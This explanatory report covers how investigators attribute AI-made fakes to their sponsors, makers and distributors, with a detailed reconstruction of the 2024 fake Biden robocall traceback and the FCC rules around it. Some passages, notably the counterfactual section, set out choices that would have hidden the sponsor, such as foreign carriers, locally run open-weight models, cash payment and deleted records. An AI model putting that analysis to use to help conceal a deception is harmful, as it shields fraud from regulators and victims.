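# Attributing AI-generated deceptive content to the people who commissioned it

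## What it means to attribute a fake to a person

Attributing a fake means establishing which person is responsible for it. The fakes covered here are deceptive recordings, images and videos made with AI, such as a cloned voice on the telephone, a photograph of an event that never happened, or a video of a politician saying words she never said. Police, telecoms regulators, journalists, online platforms and victims try to attribute such material, using evidence that ranges from the statistics of an audio file to a bank transfer. Forgery and the hiring of forgers are old practices, but AI has removed most of the skill and time that a forger used to need.

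### How people make a fake

A user of a voice-cloning service uploads a recording of the person they want to imitate, types a script and downloads speech in that person's voice. ElevenLabs, which sells such a service, recommends one to two minutes of clean audio for an instant clone but accepts as little as ten seconds. A short or noisy sample gives a worse clone. The clone is ready immediately because the service does no further training. According to ElevenLabs, the already trained model takes the sample as an extra input when it generates speech and adjusts its output to match.

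An image generator takes a written description, the prompt, and returns a picture within seconds. Many start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image that fits the prompt is left, a method known as diffusion. Video generators now produce long scenes in which voice, movement and camera work develop together, as Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, describe. They add a complication for investigators: a file may pass through several AI systems before anyone sees it, so that part of a clip comes from a camera, part from one generator and the soundtrack from another. (*Generator* here covers any AI system that produces synthetic speech, images, video or text.)

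The records available to an investigator depend largely on where the generator runs. A hosted service runs the model on a company's computers and usually requires an account, so the company can keep records of registration details, payment, network address, prompts, uploads and outputs. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that make it work. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of access black-box and the second white-box. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop leaves no records with its developer and can omit any component that marks the output.

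Many websites offer open-weight models as a hosted service, so someone other than the developer may have records. But hosting doesn't guarantee a record. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* that cloud generators often keep minimal logs.

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) describes after-the-fact detection as the only viable defense against content from open-source or uncooperative generators. This fairly describes what an analyst can do with the file, but it leaves out the calls, posts and payments connected to it, which often matter more.

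### Detection, provenance and attribution

People who see a suspicious clip tend to ask whether it is real. That question combines three separate questions, and evidence that answers one may be useless for the other two.

Detection tests whether content is synthetic. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes it as checking whether the statistical patterns in a signal better fit natural capture or artificial generation. A positive result leaves most of an investigator's work undone because, as Guan and colleagues note, knowing that an image came from an AI system does not reveal who created it, when, with which tool or for what purpose. It does not establish deception either. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) point out that synthetic material can be accurate, and that people who treat "AI-made" as a synonym for "false" misunderstand both terms.

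Provenance is where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards. Fábrega and colleagues read 49 American and European bills, laws and policy documents and found that their drafters used "watermarking" for almost anything, but agreed closely on the meaning of "content provenance": information in a file or its metadata that helps to verify its authenticity, origin or history of changes. Signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, and hidden watermarks both serve this purpose. Yet a provenance record can be genuine and intact even if the scene in the picture was staged. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that valid provenance data does not prove that the content is true, and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

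Attributing a fake to a person means identifying who is responsible for it. Guan and colleagues note that provenance standards help to check whether the claimed tool really produced an image, while investigators want to find the person behind its harmful use. Computer scientists often blur this difference by using "attribution" to mean matching a file to a generator. That match is useful, but it doesn't identify anyone who could be fined or jailed. A fake can also be attributed without being detected, as when a man confesses to commissioning a clip that no detector flags.

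Investigators of computer break-ins faced the same ambiguity earlier. David Clark and Susan Landau observed that attributing an action on the internet can mean finding the owner of a machine, its physical location or the individual responsible. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes a hypothetical attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner, Karen, has been hacked herself. The person at the keyboard is George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's leader dines with a Russian intelligence officer. Technical work may identify Karen's machine and, combined with other clues, George. Whom George was acting for is a separate question. Lin describes this as the difference between asking who did it and asking who is to blame.

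### Sponsor, maker and distributor

A fake can involve three roles. The *sponsor* is the person who commissioned the fake, whether or not they also made or distributed it. The *maker* is the person who used an AI tool to produce it. The *distributor* is the person or company that sent or posted it. Someone who acts alone also counts as the sponsor.

*Information Disorder*, a 2017 Council of Europe report by Wardle and Derakhshan, also distinguishes the creation, production and distribution of a false message, because different people with different motives may handle each. The planner of a state campaign, for example, has quite different motives from the low-paid workers who write the posts. The European Union's regulation on political advertising defines the sponsor as whoever requests an advertisement or has it prepared or published on their behalf, and defines the publisher separately.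 If a third party paid for the advertisement, the accompanying notice must also identify the payer.

Four invented cases show where the definitions hold and where they strain.

Suppose a tenant clones his landlord's voice from a voicemail, produces a message promising to return the deposit, and emails it to the letting agent. The tenant is the sponsor, maker and distributor, so evidence that identifies the person in one role also identifies the person in the other two. But the letting agent cannot know this at the start. Evidence that the tenant sent the email does not rule out the possibility that a friend made the recording or suggested it.

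A freelance audio producer accepts a paid job from a client she has never met to make a thirty-second clip of the mayor's voice announcing that a bridge has closed. The client tells her the clip is for an emergency drill, then hires a messaging company to send it to every household in town on election day. The producer is the maker, the messaging company is the distributor and the client is the sponsor. These terms don't imply guilt. The producer operated the tool, and her name may be the first one investigators find, but she believed she was helping with a drill. Lin draws the same distinction between apparent and real responsibility, using the example of an office worker whose computer deletes a colleague's file because an intruder tricked her.

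In the third, harder case, a comedian generates a video of the finance minister juggling gold bars in parliament and posts it with a caption that makes the joke plain. A stranger copies the video, drops the caption and presents it as news, and a million people believe it. Tracing the file would correctly identify the comedian as the person who commissioned and made the video, but would badly mislead anyone looking for the source of the deception. That source is the stranger, who distributed the video as fact but did not generate it. The roles therefore have to attach to particular acts. The comedian sponsored a joke, and the stranger distributed a false news report that, as far as anyone can tell, had no sponsor. Jia and colleagues note that the person who publishes a file may not be the person who generated it. Guan and colleagues describe a harmless generated street scene that becomes a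 threat when somebody posts it with the words "I know your address".

Finally, a political committee might publish an AI-generated video of its opponent admitting to a bribe and put the committee's name at the end. The sponsor is easy to identify, but viewers may still believe the confession happened, because the name does not tell them the video is fake. The committee may also be a shell for someone else. The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which the European Commission says applies in full from 10 October 2025, addresses this by requiring advertisements to identify any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. But it relies first on what sponsors declare about themselves, and people who commission illegal fakes have little reason to declare their involvement.

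### The attribution chain and its two routes

The *attribution chain* connects a fake to its sponsor. It runs from the file or call to a generator or network, then to an account, a person and the sponsor. An investigator can follow it along the *generation route*, through the tool that produced the fake, or the *distribution route*, through the calls, posts, messages or payments that spread it.

| Link | Generation route | Distribution route |
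|---|---|---|
| Fake to system | Traces in the file or a watermark indicate a generator | Call records or the address of a post indicate a telephone company or platform |
| System to account | The AI company searches its account records | The telephone company or platform looks up its customer |
| Account to person | Payment and network records suggest who the maker is | Payment and network records suggest who the distributor is |
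| Person to sponsor | Investigators ask who commissioned the maker | Investigators ask who commissioned the distributor |

Each step in tracing a fake to a person can fail. A forensic analyst may recognize the family of models that made it but be unable to tell which company's service ran the model. Getting from an account to a person is harder than it looks. Investigators usually take a network address, find the internet provider that controls it and subpoena the subscriber's name, as Lin describes. But the provider may have deleted its logs after a short time, or may share one address among many customers. Even when investigators get a name, the subscriber may not be the culprit, because people share accounts and thieves steal them. Lin compares the problem to a fatal road accident in which the police know whose car it was but not who was driving.

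Technical evidence is usually of little help with the last link, between the maker and the person who commissioned the fake. A maker's computer may hold the prompt, the voice sample and the finished clip without any sign that someone else asked for them. Lin concludes that technical forensics alone cannot determine on whose behalf a person acted. Investigators have to learn that from messages, contracts, payments or someone willing to talk.

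Having two routes is useful because they pass through different companies. If the client in the bridge case had made the clip at home on an open-weight model, the generation route would end almost at once, since no AI company would have an account to search. The distribution route would remain, because the messaging company would still have a customer, an invoice and a payment. If he had instead made the clip on a hosted service, paid for with his own credit card, and posted it from a throwaway account on a café's network, the distribution route would fail but the generation route might lead straight to him. In the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024, which imitated President Biden's voice, investigators could trace the people responsible through the telephone network without identifying the voice generator.

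A sponsor who wants to stay hidden therefore has to conceal their link to both the generation and the distribution of the fake. Some do this by generating it with an open-weight model and sending it from a disposable identity. Tracing generation and tracing distribution can also correctly identify different people. In the comedian's case, the first leads to the comedian and the second to the stranger.

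When both routes lead to the same person, the case becomes much stronger, provided that the routes are independent. Lin illustrates this with several radars that each detect a faint target in the same spot. Any one of them may be wrong, but it is unlikely that all of them are. If each route would mislead an investigator one time in ten and the errors were independent, both would mislead together one time in a hundred. But if a thief used the same stolen identity to open the AI account and the messaging account, the second route would repeat the error of the first. Jia and colleagues similarly warn that agreement among technical signals means little until someone has worked out what the signals have in common.

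### How much certainty is enough

Lin lists the terms American lawyers use for the strength of evidence, from weakest to strongest: reasonable suspicion, probable cause, substantial evidence, preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most civil cases require a preponderance, which means more likely than not, while criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The lower standards matter because suspicion too weak to support a verdict may still justify a warrant, which may produce the records needed to support one.

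Outside the courts there is no agreed scale of proof. Jia and colleagues propose that the strength of the evidence should match the consequences of acting on it, so a detector score may be enough to send a clip for human review but far too weak for a public accusation. In their example, a detector catches 90% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If 100 of 10,000 clips are synthetic, it flags 90 synthetic clips and 99 real ones, so a flagged clip has about a 48% chance of being synthetic. That is just short of "more likely than not", and the flag doesn't identify who made the clip.

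Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. If an investigator is 90% sure of each of the four links, given the ones before it, the whole chain is about 66% likely to be right. That would meet a civil standard of proof but fall far short of a criminal one. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, the investigator would have to be almost 99% sure of each link.

Different users, however, need different parts of the chain. To close an account, a platform has to connect the fake to the account but doesn't have to learn who owns it. Its terms of service usually give it wide discretion, and it can restore the account if it was wrong.

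When a newspaper names someone as responsible for a fake, a correction rarely reaches as many people as the accusation. No statute sets how sure an editor must be, but defamation law creates pressure to be careful. In England, a newspaper that pleads truth as its defense must show that the accusation is more likely true than not. In the United States, a public figure who sues must show that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An editor can also claim less, and Jia and colleagues advise stopping at the narrowest attribution that the evidence justifies. For a newspaper, that might mean reporting that a man's credit card was used to pay for the account, without suggesting that he ordered the clip.

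A regulator in the United States generally needs a preponderance of the evidence to impose a fine. Sometimes it can act without identifying the sponsor, which is the hardest link to establish. For example, it can penalize a messaging company that ignored a duty to check its customers.

Criminal courts require the most proof. Prosecutors must prove the defendant's identity beyond reasonable doubt and, for most deception offenses, what the defendant knew and intended as well. Judges may also exclude evidence that investigators obtained improperly. In the bridge case, for example, the freelance producer's AI provider could close her account based on its own records, and a newspaper could accurately report that she made the recording. But a jury that accepted all of those facts might still acquit her because she thought the recording was for a drill.

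## How the fake Biden robocall was traced to its sponsor

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, a Texas company called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 automated calls to voters in New Hampshire. A recorded voice that sounded like President Biden's told Democrats to save their vote for November and warned that voting in the state's presidential primary, two days away, would only help Donald Trump. Caller ID showed the mobile number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who had nothing to do with the calls. Biden had kept his name off the ballot, and Sullivan was treasurer of a group asking Democrats to turn out and write it in.

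The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, gives the fullest account of how investigators identified Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls. Its footnotes cite the source of almost every fact the FCC relied on, so a reader can tell which evidence identified Kramer and which only confirmed what investigators already knew.

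### From the voters' phones to Kramer's name

At about 6:17 p.m., Sullivan got a call from a man who had just received a political call that appeared to come from her number. By eight o'clock, she had received calls from ten more unfamiliar numbers. She called one back and reached a woman who described a message from the president. At 9:11 the next morning, Sullivan emailed the state attorney general's office.

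Kramer's choice of Sullivan's phone number gave the authorities a well-connected complainant within fifteen hours. He wanted a New Hampshire area code because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he found her number in her group's federal election filings. He later told investigators he had picked it because he knew she would "blow it up".

That same Monday, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office announced in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) that the voice seemed to be artificial and the number spoofed (falsified on the recipient's screen). It asked recipients to send in the date, time and content of their calls. Investigators needed these details because a traceback starts from a specific call. Two call-screening companies, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped identify the calls. The office then asked the Industry Traceback Group, the telephone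 industry's tracing body, to follow them back from provider to provider.

This procedure works even if the caller spoofs the number displayed, because each provider can look up who handed it the call. Kramer seems to have believed otherwise. Paul Carpenter, who made the recording, later declared in a civil suit that Kramer had told him nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed.

By 31 January, ten days after the calls, the traceback group had answered an FCC subpoena and identified Lingo Telecom as the originating provider, the first telephone company in the path, for some of the calls. Lingo had named its customer, Life Corporation of Texas. According to Axios' *Fake Biden robocall traced to companies in Texas, New Hampshire AG says*, Lingo said it had found and suspended the account on the day investigators contacted it. But according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability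 for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo, the company had carried only 3,978 of the 9,581 calls. The other 5,603 presumably entered the network through other providers that also had Life as a customer, so investigators did not depend entirely on Lingo to trace the calls.

On 6 February the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, in *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), identified the source of the calls as Life Corporation and "an individual named Walter Monk", whom press reports described as the company's owner. The office added at the end of the release that it was still investigating whether Life had worked for anyone else. This caveat was needed because someone who read only the first paragraph could easily have thought Monk was the author of the fake. The FCC's evidence gives no reason to think he commissioned it. Investigators had traced the calls to the company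 that put them onto the network, but they needed its customer records to trace them further.

Those records arrived the next day. Answering an FCC subpoena on 7 February, Life reported that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used its equipment to send the calls, and that Voice Broadcasting's client was Steve Kramer. Life also produced his emails:

- On Friday 19 January he asked for a Sunday-night robocall to roughly 25,000 numbers.
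- On Saturday he sent a list of likely Democratic voters and told the company to start at 6:15 p.m. and to leave the message on answering machines too. About half an hour later he sent the recording.
- On Sunday he told the company to display Sullivan's number.

This evidence is unusually good because it ties one named man to the audio, the target list, the timing and the false number, and he wrote all of it before anyone was investigating him. Voice Broadcasting also knew him, because he had been sending election calls through the company since 2010, according to the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Amended Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), a filing in the civil suit. If the FCC's footnotes date Life's answer correctly, the regulator had the sponsor's name seventeen days after the calls, sixteen days before the public did.

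### The magician's account

On Friday 23 February, NBC News revealed who had made the voice. It published an interview with Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, who said that Kramer had hired him to produce the audio. Carpenter told his story the same day to the Associated Press, which reported it in *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). He had met Kramer the previous year, and Kramer had first hired him to imitate Senator Lindsey Graham. Carpenter said he had assumed that Kramer worked for Biden and that a cloned voice would save Biden a trip to the studio.

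Carpenter gave both news organizations screenshots of his texts and of a payment on Venmo, an app for sending money. The FCC later obtained the emails as well. They show that Kramer sent the script at 8:57 on the morning of Saturday 20 January and said he wanted to pass the finished product to his "tech" that day. Carpenter returned two versions at 10:13. According to PolitiFact, he told NBC that the recording took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 over Venmo the same day, in two payments.

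On Monday morning, when the calls were already in the news, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to an article and the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter says that he phoned Kramer immediately, and that Kramer laughed it off and told him to delete the emails.

Carpenter told the Associated Press that he contacted an NBC reporter because he had learned of criminal investigations and become nervous. The official inquiry may therefore have prompted him to come forward, but it also gave him a reason to play down his part, as he did when he said, "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it." The emails and Kramer both support his account of who hired him. His account of what he knew is harder to accept in full, because the script told listeners that their vote would make a difference in November, "not this Tuesday", and the accompanying email gave a launch time. Kramer, however, has said that Carpenter did not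 know how the recording would be used.

On Sunday 25 February, Kramer admitted that he had commissioned the call, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall*. The FCC dates his public admission to the following day, when he gave interviews. He told the Associated Press reporter Holly Ramer that he had meant to draw attention to the dangers of AI and to stay quiet until after that weekend's South Carolina primary, but that Carpenter had gone to NBC first (Ramer 2024, *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*). If this is true, Carpenter's disclosure brought the confession forward by a few days at most. But a man who intends to confess within weeks has little reason to ask a witness to destroy emails, and the "Shhhhhhh" also casts doubt on his explanation.

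His confession also got details wrong. He gave the date as Sunday 20 January, which was a Saturday, put the number of calls at 5,000, and said he had hired Life, when his emails had gone to Voice Broadcasting. He said the company knew nothing of the content beforehand, but Voice Broadcasting had the recording a day early and, with his permission, added a sentence to the end. His claim can be true only if nobody there listened to the rest. These errors don't cast doubt on his involvement, but they are a good reason to check a confession against documents.

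The exact number of calls is uncertain. The figure of 9,581 comes from Life. Shortly before the FCC published its case against Lingo in May 2024, Lingo reported that it had signed 13,235 of Life's calls, apparently all showing the same false phone number. The FCC did not have time to check this figure and left it out of its calculations.

### Subpoenas, journalists and Kramer's own words

Most of the evidence linking Kramer to the calls came from subpoenas. The traceback group, Life, Kramer and Carpenter all produced records, which together cover the route of the calls, the instructions, the two versions of the audio and the payment.

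The FCC relied heavily on the press for its evidence about the recording itself. It cited news reports to show that the voice resembled Biden's, and a televised White House briefing to show that he had not recorded the message. It named ElevenLabs as the source of the voice-cloning software based on NBC's interview with Carpenter and a blog post by Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company that had analyzed the audio privately, but it cited no record from ElevenLabs. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office had been more cautious on 6 February, when it acknowledged media reports about ElevenLabs but could not confirm them.

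On 27 January, Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* an unnamed source's claim that ElevenLabs had already traced the recording to a user and suspended the account. It was unclear whether the company had told the state. If the source was right, ElevenLabs could have pointed investigators to the maker eleven days before Life Corporation named the sponsor. The FCC did not need that help because its case concerned the false caller ID, which is unlawful whichever tool produced the voice.

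Kramer supplied details that were missing from the documents. FCC and state investigators interviewed him on 29 February, the day after he had talked at length on a podcast. He said that he wrote the script himself and included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. He also explained why the Venmo payment seemed to point to his father, who he said kept track of such payments for him because some of the people he hired had no bank accounts.

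Kramer is also the only source the FCC cites for the claim that nobody else was behind the calls. There was reason to ask whether someone was, because he had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden in the primary. The Phillips campaign had paid him $260,000 in December and January, and told the Associated Press that the money was for getting on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. It denounced the robocall and denied any part in it. Kramer supported the campaign's account, and no evidence in the FCC's order contradicts them. But the evidence that Kramer commissioned the fake is much stronger than the evidence that nobody directed him to do it.

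The table sets out the links in the order in which an investigator would follow them. All dates are in 2024.

| Link | Evidence | Source | Date known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to Lingo | Traceback of specific calls | Industry Traceback Group, under subpoena | By 31 January |
| Lingo to Life | Lingo named its customer | Industry Traceback Group, under subpoena | By 31 January |
| Life to Voice Broadcasting | Life reported who had used its equipment | Life, under subpoena | 7 February |
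| Voice Broadcasting to Kramer | Client's name; emails with the audio, voter list and false number | Life, under subpoena | 7 February; public on 23 February |
| Recording to ElevenLabs | Forensic analysis; the maker's account | Pindrop; Carpenter, through NBC News | By 27 January; 23 February |
| ElevenLabs to an account | No company record cited by the FCC | Unnamed source in the press | Reported 27 January |
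| Recording to Carpenter | His disclosure; emails returning two versions | NBC News; Kramer, under subpoena | 23 February; 20 March |
| Carpenter to Kramer | Texts and Venmo record; Kramer's admission; emailed script | Carpenter, through the press; Kramer's statement; Kramer, under subpoena | 23 February; 25 February; 20 March |
| Kramer to anyone above him | Kramer's denial | His podcast and investigators' interviews | 28 and 29 February |

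### Changing one fact at a time

Kramer was easier to find because he used American companies, one of which had known him for years, and put his instructions in writing. Imagining each of these facts changed, one at a time, gives some idea of which ones the investigation depended on.

If he had hired a calling company abroad, the traceback would have led to a gateway provider, the American company that accepts calls from a foreign one and passes them on. The FCC explains that, under the industry's system for signing calls, a gateway's signature means it has no relationship with the person who originated the call. Insurance Journal reports that the traceback group had identified Lingo itself as the gateway for 61 suspected illegal calls from overseas since 2021. A gateway can name the foreign company that sent it the traffic, but American regulators then have to get the client's name from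 that company, which may be able to ignore their subpoenas.

State attorneys general may have little information to work with when they pursue a provider. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a coalition of state attorneys general, wrote to a provider in India about its failure to meet FCC rules on registration or on cooperating with tracebacks. The notice has no street address, and the task force sent it by email.

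With a foreign provider, investigators would therefore have been unable to connect the calls to the client's account, the source of Kramer's name on 7 February. They would have needed Carpenter to identify him. Carpenter would still have had his texts and emails, but he came forward because news of the investigation frightened him, and he might have been less frightened if it had stalled overseas.

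An open-weight voice model would have made the sponsor little harder to trace. If Carpenter had run one on his own laptop, Pindrop could at best have named the model, and there would have been no user account to trace. Investigators would probably have lost a record of who paid, since ElevenLabs required a credit card for voice cloning, as Murphy and colleagues note. But the FCC never cited such a record, and the emails between the two men would have been the same.

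Paying Carpenter in cash would have avoided the Venmo record. Cash was a realistic option at one stage, because Carpenter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Concord Monitor, that he and Kramer were staying in the same New Orleans house when they discussed making audio with AI. Without the payment record, the link between maker and sponsor would have been weaker but would still have held, because an emailed script and two emailed recordings are better evidence than $150 from an account in someone else's name. The FCC's account of how Kramer ordered the calls relies on emails and does not mention a payment. A false name and a new email address would have protected him far better than cash when ordering the calls, if Voice Broadcasting had accepted an order from a stranger.

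If Carpenter had kept quiet, the FCC would still have had Kramer's name from Life and the recording he had supplied, but it would have been less certain to find out who made the recording. Kramer did hand over the emails that identify Carpenter, but not until 20 March, nearly a month after NBC's report had left him little to gain by hiding them. If both men had deleted their copies, investigators might have known who ordered the fake but never learned who made it. Carpenter's silence would probably also have kept Kramer's name from the public for longer. Even on the day NBC named Kramer, the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating him.

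Two of these changes together would have hurt the case much more. If the provider had been foreign and the contractor had stayed silent, investigators would have lost both sources of Kramer's name, and their best remaining lead would have been the ElevenLabs account. That account might have led them to Carpenter, and a search of his phone might then have led them to Kramer. If Carpenter had also used an open-weight model, there would have been no account to ask about.

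## Tracing a phone call back to the caller

Investigators traced the calls that New Hampshire voters received back to Life Corporation using records that telephone companies keep of the calls they pass on.

### How a call travels and why its number can be false

Suppose a charity in Arizona uses an internet calling service to call a woman in Maine. The calling service is the *originating provider*. It probably has no direct connection to the woman's phone company, so it pays a wholesale carrier to take the call, and that carrier may pay another. These carriers are *intermediate providers*. The woman's phone company, the *terminating provider*, makes her phone ring. Companies along the path charge each other for traffic, so they have a reason to log when a call arrived, which number it was for and which company sent it.

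Tracing a call does not rely on caller ID. The caller's equipment or the originating provider adds the displayed number to the message that sets up the call, and the companies further along normally pass it on unchanged. Callers can have a good reason to change the number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for new rules on telephone companies, gives the example of a business that displays its main number instead of the number of a line it uses only for outgoing calls. But a caller can also enter a stranger's number. The Truth in Caller ID Act prohibits this only if the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

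Placing thousands of calls is also cheap. According to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), its latest annual report to Congress, wholesale calls to American mobile phones cost less than a cent a minute. Some providers bill in six-second steps, so short calls cost even less. Many of the small internet companies that specialize in this traffic have few staff, rent their servers and sign up customers online.

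### Following the call backwards

A traceback covers the same path in the opposite direction. The Industry Traceback Group, whose members are telephone companies, runs it through an online portal:

1. The group enters the details of one specific call and notifies the terminating provider.
2. That provider finds the call in its records and names the company that delivered it.
3. The group puts the same question to the company just named, and repeats this with each company along the path.
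4. The trace ends at the originating provider, which can identify its customer, or at a company that cannot or will not answer.

The group may then refer the case to the FCC, the Justice Department or a state attorney general. The group accepts a call for tracing only if the source is credible and its staff judge the traffic to be fraudulent, abusive or unlawful. Requests generally come from telephone companies, call-screening companies, law enforcement and organizations that callers have impersonated, so a voter with a suspicious voicemail usually has to go through one of them.

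Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for every company on the call's path. The TRACED Act, which became law in December 2019, changed this by requiring the FCC to register a single consortium to run tracebacks and to report on its work every year. The FCC has chosen the Industry Traceback Group six times in a row, the group's executive director told a House committee (Bercu, 2025). The group was the only applicant in 2024.

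Since 8 January 2024, thirteen days before the fake Biden calls, providers have had to answer a traceback request within 24 hours. Traces that year averaged 4.9 hops from one company to the next, so even if every company used the full 24 hours, a typical trace would take about five days.

The FCC can enforce the duty to answer tracebacks through its Robocall Mitigation Database. Every provider that carries calls on American networks must file there and certify, under penalty of perjury, that it will answer them on time. Providers may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't in the database, so removing a company effectively disconnects it.

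### Signed caller ID

STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for signing calls, is meant to expose a false number during the call, whereas a traceback works around it afterward. The originating provider creates a record containing its name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C, known as the attestation level. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the call. The terminating provider uses the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it. Signing requires a digital certificate, which a provider can get only with a token from the system's administrator.

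The attestation level expresses how much the signing provider claims to know:

| Level | Does the signer know its customer? | Does it vouch for the customer's right to use the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | No |

Gateway providers typically give calls from abroad a C attestation. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology, so a call may lose its signature if it crosses older equipment. A traceback can still succeed because it relies on the companies' own records.

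### What Lingo's signature proved

Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls an A-level attestation, although a B would have matched what it knew. Lingo knew its direct customer, Life Corporation, which had been with it for a long time, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. But the number belonged to Kathleen Sullivan, and Lingo had not checked whether Life's own customers had any right to use it, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The FCC went further when it announced its proposed fine, accusing Lingo of making no effort at all to verify the number.

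The signature was therefore good evidence that Lingo had put the calls on the network, but no evidence that Sullivan had made them, because cryptography protects Lingo's statement from tampering without checking whether it is true. No attestation level covers the content of a call, either. If Kramer had displayed a number he was entitled to use, Lingo could properly have given an A to calls playing the same cloned voice.

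A false A-level attestation can misinform an investigator, and it can also help a deceptive call get through, because phone companies use attestation levels to help decide which calls to block or label as suspicious. There is no public evidence on whether Lingo's attestation helped these calls get through.

The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million and settled for $1 million in August 2024. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the settlement allows Lingo to give a call an A-level attestation only if Lingo itself supplied the caller's number. Sullivan's number would not have qualified. Lingo must also verify each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and refuse traffic from companies that do not respond to tracebacks.

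Lingo's error was not unusual. The FCC cites a filing by TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that also sells caller-identification services. According to the filing, the ten providers that one vendor ranked as originating the most robocalls had signed 89.4% of their calls with an A.

### What tracebacks achieved in 2024

The FCC's latest annual report, published in December 2025, gives figures for 2024. Most of them come from a letter by the Industry Traceback Group (2025).

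| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected unlawful robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Providers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Providers identified for the first time | 270 | 275 |
| Providers that did not respond to three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed tracebacks after which the caller was warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |
| Subpoenas and similar demands to the group | 198 | 330 |

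Neither the report nor the letter gives the number of tracebacks that reached an originating provider, the most important figure for attribution. The 69% can't substitute for it, because it covers only completed tracebacks and measures what the originating provider did about the caller. A provider can cut off an account without knowing who was behind it. The count of 77 providers that did not respond is a minimum, because it leaves out any company that ignored only one or two requests.

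However, 3,606 tracebacks can cover far more than 3,606 calls because the group traces a sample from each calling campaign. A single successful trace may lead to the source of millions of calls.

Signatures helped in many of these cases, but an investigator who went straight to the signer would sometimes have questioned the wrong company. The group found a signing provider on the call's path in 70% of tracebacks. In 336 tracebacks of calls with an A attestation, the signer was not the originating provider, and nine providers had signed such calls without appearing on the path.

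### The proposals of 2026

In April and May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring telephone companies to find out more about the people and companies whose calls they carry. Existing rules require an originating provider to know its customers but let it decide how.

In its April proposal, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the FCC asks whether originating providers should have to collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and a second telephone number. High-volume customers would also have to say how they intend to use the service, such as for marketing or a political campaign, and give the internet address they will call from. Providers would check these details against supporting records. They would keep the information for four years after the customer leaves, a year less than banks keep similar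 records, to match the time limit for penalizing illegal spoofing.

Most of this is still posed as questions. The document's one firm proposal is a base penalty of $2,500 for each call that breaks the rule. That would come to about $9.9 million for the 3,978 fake Biden calls that the FCC attributed to Lingo, while the settlement worked out to roughly $250 a call.

Even so, the new checks might not have revealed Kramer's name any sooner. Lingo's customer was Life, an established company that would probably have passed them, and Kramer was a client of Life's sister company. The FCC also asks whether providers should gather more information from customers that use dialing platforms that have weak customer checks, which is closer to the problem in Kramer's case.

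Telephone companies objected before the vote, and the FCC refers to their letters in its questions. WISPA, a trade association of mostly small internet providers, worried about the burden on small companies. The wireless association CTIA and the Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet calling companies, wanted providers to be able to treat different customers differently. The coalition and INCOMPAS, another trade association, favored general guidance that would protect providers from penalties if they followed it. The Cloud Communications Alliance asked the FCC to let providers rely on identity checks that another company had already done. The FCC declined for now, saying this could create a loophole.

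Numeracle, which sells identity verification for business callers, objected that originating providers cannot be trusted to vet customers because they earn more when they carry more calls. Numeracle has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Lingo's conduct is consistent with it.

The May proposal concerns *upstream providers*, the companies that pass calls to a provider. It would require every provider to collect information about them, review their compliance with FCC rules, verify what they say, monitor their traffic and act on signs of trouble. Providers would do this before signing or renewing a contract and whenever new evidence appeared. They would also have to block unsigned internet-based calls at every point on a call's path, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

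One argument for checking companies rather than callers is that there are far fewer of them. The United States has about 471 million retail telephone connections but only 10,872 providers in the FCC's database. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyzes robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had examined. But identifying the bad providers has not always been enough to stop the calls. According to the National Consumer Law Center, other providers kept carrying SK Teleco's scam calls even after learning from repeated tracebacks where the calls came from.

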